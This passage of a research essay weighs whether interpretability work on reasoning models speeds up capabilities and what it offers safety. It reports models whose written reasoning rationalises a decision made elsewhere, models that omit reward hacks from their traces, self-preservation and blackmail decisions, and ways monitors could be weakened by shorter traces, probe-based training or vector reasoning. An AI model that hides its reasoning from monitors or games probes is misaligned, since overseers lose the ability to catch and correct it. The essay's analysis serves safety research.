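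### Reasons the effect has been small

Attention-based credit assignment is the only route from finding to method that both depends on a finding about model internals and probably beats simpler alternatives. Its gains were usually a few percentage points, and it was tested on models with at most 8 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues describe two obstacles to going further: training sparse autoencoders on very large reasoning models costs too much, and many findings don't carry over to other architectures or training runs.

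Researchers also understand reasoning less well than the number of papers suggests. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team called the area "extremely neglected". Their example is a model that pursues a wrong approach for 50 sentences, writes "Wait", checks its work, solves the problem another way in 40 sentences and then checks again. The final answer is probably copied from earlier in the trace. The hard part may have been choosing the second approach or noticing that the first had failed. Researchers can't easily tell which with standard tools, because these analyze one pass through the network with the text held fixed. However, spillover doesn't require deep understanding, since SEALused only keyword rules and an average to build its steering vector.

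Any method that uses a model's internals also has to compete with better data. The Google DeepMind team calls better data an "extremely strong baseline" and expects that developers would need significant success before they rebuilt their training software around internals. The team was discussing safety training, but the same obstacles apply to training for performance. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025, Nanda attributed the past decade of progress in machine learning to simple, flexible algorithms and huge amounts of data, rather than careful network design.

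Researchers who wanted better performance found many of the useful signals themselves. VinePPO used resampling to estimate the value of steps several months before *Thought Anchors* appeared, and *DAPO* dealt with entropy collapse as a practical training problem. If these researchers would soon have found the rest too, research done for understanding or safety has sped them up only a little.

### H3 and the debate before reasoning models

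The best-known earlier example of spillover is H3, a language model architecture from December 2022. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presents it as a real case of what had been a mostly theoretical worry. H3 uses state space models, which carry a running summary of the text, whereas a standard model uses attention to compare each token with all earlier ones. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation for attention, but only slightly more than doubles it for a state space model.

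The link to interpretability is a test called associative recall, in which a model reads pairs of items and must supply the second item when it sees the first again. The H3 paper sketches how a two-layer attention model could solve this, drawing on Anthropic's research on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The paper on Hyena, a later architecture that built on H3, also credits research on the inner workings of transformers.

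The case study predicted that neither architecture would become the state of the art. One commenter went further and said that no capability advance credited to interpretability had produced real progress, let alone progress that lasted as models grew. This is close to the most optimistic position in the debate, that transparency research has almost no effect on capabilities. Another commenter replied that interpretability had improved safety just as rarely, and that general findings would mostly help capabilities because more people work on capabilities and the problems are easier.

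Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that interpretability has improved models many times. His examples include H3, the later BASED architecture, improvements to vision models, and a 2013 image classifier that was the best of its time. None came from research on reasoning models. The 2013 classifier is also a clearer success than anything reasoning interpretability has produced so far, so these examples don't suggest that spillover from reasoning research is unusually large.

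Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports interpretability research, but in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he encouraged researchers to keep findings that could significantly advance capabilities within a network of people committed to not using them that way. He guessed that the field wasn't yet close to such findings, but expected that if it ever understood models well enough to matter for safety, it would find serious capability improvements first. He considered it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private than interpretability findings.

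Keeping interpretability research on reasoning models secret would probably have achieved little so far. A company without access to the research on backtracking vectors could still have used a length penalty, and a company without stopping probes could have measured output confidence. Soares's argument would apply more strongly to a finding that had a large effect and no black-box equivalent.

Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the safety lab Apollo Research, is more optimistic. In *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022), he argues that a tool for understanding models helps safety immediately, for example by showing that a system is dangerous and needs to be switched off, but that using the same insight to build a better model takes further work. He also thinks that safety more or less requires interpretability, whereas capability researchers can just try a change and see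 whether the score improves.

The first part of this argument is weak for reasoning models. Once researchers have a vector that increases backtracking, they can shorten traces with little further work by subtracting it. Hobbhahn acknowledges that understanding one specific phenomenon very well may give the defender almost no advantage. His example of a possible risk was Nanda's analysis of how a small network suddenly learns to generalize. Nanda replied that this kind of work worried him least, since it concerned toy models far from the state of the art. That reason doesn't apply to research on distilled R1 or Qwen3, which people use. The second part of Hobbhahn's argument has held up better, because developers have shortened reasoning substantially without looking inside the model.

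### How the definition changes the answer

Nanda's short definition of mechanistic interpretability is using a model's internals to understand it. Potts also includes informal analyses of how networks learn and behave. Mckernon and Shovelain cast an even broader net, and their examples of risky insight include DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which showed how model size should grow with computing power, a result that did not require examining a model's internals.

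| Finding or method | Narrow definition (internals, used to understand) | Broad definition (any analysis of how models behave) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backtracking and confidence directions | Yes | Yes |
| Attention patterns used for credit | Yes | Yes |
| Resampling steps | No, it uses only text | Yes |
| Token entropy | No, it uses output probabilities | Yes |
| Attention scores for cache eviction | Doubtful, since they rank tokens without explaining the model | Yes |

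The last two rows matter most because they include the only methods with public signs of use, the entropy script in the verl training library and SnapKV in NVIDIA's compression library. Spillover from reasoning interpretability has reached widely available software under the broad definition, but consists mostly of experiments on small models under the narrow one. Even under the broad definition, SnapKV is a doubtful example because it didn't rely on any finding about reasoning.

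To count as spillover, a capability gain also has to come from research done for understanding or safety. The team behind attention-based credit set out to improve training. It used the receiver heads from *Thought Anchors* as a check, but selected tokens with its own measures. Its method is better described as capabilities research that uses interpretability tools. Counting all such work as spillover would make safety-motivated researchers responsible for results they didn't produce or make much easier.

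The narrow definition is more useful to someone deciding whether to work on reasoning interpretability, because avoiding the field would not have stopped anyone from computing token entropy. Under that definition, findings from reasoning research take unusually few steps to apply, but their effect has been small.

### What the same findings offer safety

The case for the research also depends on its safety benefits, such as exposing deliberation that is only for show. *Reasoning Theater* found that some of R1's deliberation was of this kind.

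Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for the same pattern in decisions about actions. Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a function that sets the volume. A linear probe on the activations just before the reasoning began predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on two benchmarks. They then steered the models along the average difference between "tool" and "no tool" activations, which reversed up to 79% of decisions. Steering with a vector for an unrelated true-or-false distinction reversed none.

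In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen responds that it can't play songs. With steering, its reasoning trace identifies the same mismatch but then justifies setting the volume to 100, and Qwen does so. Someone who read only the trace would think the argument had produced the decision.

This is good evidence that written reasoning can justify a decision that came from elsewhere, but weaker evidence that it usually does. The 79% came from steering at 30 times the natural difference between the two kinds of activations. At four times the difference, steering reversed only 3% to 16% of decisions when the models reasoned first. The probe may also partly detect whether the prompt offers a suitable tool, which often determines the right decision before any reasoning. Its early predictions agreed with those at the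 end of the reasoning only a little over 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed some decisions.

Such checks matter because models often fail to mention things that influenced their answers. According to Hu and colleagues, internal representations tend to be a more reliable guide to a model's state than its written reasoning. The Google DeepMind team wants to use such evidence to tell whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or just confused. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a model his team investigated, which seemed to be trying to preserve itself, was "just really confused". Resampling helps with the same problem. *Thought Branches* used it to show that statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on the blackmail decisions it studied.

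In August 2025, Potts still could not point to a clear safety success for interpretability. He noted that when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and system prompt. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are a good candidate for a first success, but they didn't rely on findings about backtracking or stopping. The safety benefits of reasoning interpretability are therefore also mostly potential.

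The safety benefits may be harder to replace than the capability benefits. A length penalty can replace a steering vector, but reading a trace more carefully can't establish that it is honest. Forced answering can reveal a settled answer without using activations, but it requires generating extra tokens. Probes mostly reuse computation the model has already done, and Nanda stresses that a monitor has to use little compute because it runs on every response. If a company had already installed a probe to save tokens, adding one to detect deception would be easier, so some capability spillover could help safety.

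Spillover into training is riskier. The Google DeepMind team warns that enough training pressure breaks any intervention on a model's internals. If developers rewarded a model according to a confidence probe, the model could learn to produce the activations the probe detects, making the probe less useful to an overseer. Steering or stopping a finished model doesn't carry this risk, because its weights stay the same.

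### Whether shorter traces leave less to monitor

A shorter trace gives a monitor fewer chances to notice a problem. Suppose a model mentions a harmful plan in five sentences, and a monitor has an independent 30% chance of catching each one. The monitor would catch the plan 83% of the time, but only 51% of the time if shortening removed three of those sentences.

The loss depends on which text is removed. In Luo and Chen's 2026 tests, most of the text that DoubtLess removed came after the correct answer first appeared. For a mathematics problem, that text reveals little about how the model found the answer. But in an agent's trace, similar hesitation might be the only sign that the model predicts the user would object.

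Other results from 2026 also give reason for caution. The deletions in *Hiding in Plain Sight* made traces harder to follow, and cache eviction weakened the written support for correct answers in Ai, He and Guo's tests. This evidence is only indirect, because neither study measured how often a monitor misses misbehaviour. In Koh and colleagues' tests, reasoning moved into the answer section instead of disappearing, and a monitor that reads only the thinking block would miss it there.

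Moderate shortening probably wouldn't let a model hide a complicated plan. The Google DeepMind team estimates that a model with about 50 layers can perform around 100 sequential steps in a single pass, but about 100,000 over 1,000 tokens. Halving the trace would leave about 50,000, and any computation that needed more than 100 sequential steps would still have to pass through the text. This fits Hu and colleagues' summary of the research on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. Models often reveal the hack in their reasoning when it takes many steps, but frequently leave it out when it is simple. Shorter traces would most weaken monitors that rely on remarks the model doesn't need to make to carry out the hack.

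Shorter reasoning can also improve safety. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which forcing models to reason more briefly made their answers less harmful, apparently because unsafe reasoning leads to unsafe answers.

How a developer shortens the trace may matter as much as its length. A length penalty puts training pressure on the written reasoning, and the Google DeepMind team warns that such pressure could accidentally make the reasoning less informative. To test this directly, researchers could take models with known misbehaviour, shorten their traces to the same length using either a penalty, steering or early stopping, and compare how often a monitor catches the misbehaviour under each method.

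The most extreme way to shorten the text is to have the model reason in vectors instead of words. The Google DeepMind team thinks the field will probably move this way eventually, because a vector can carry much more information than a token. Monitors could then no longer read the reasoning directly and would need interpretability to translate it into language.
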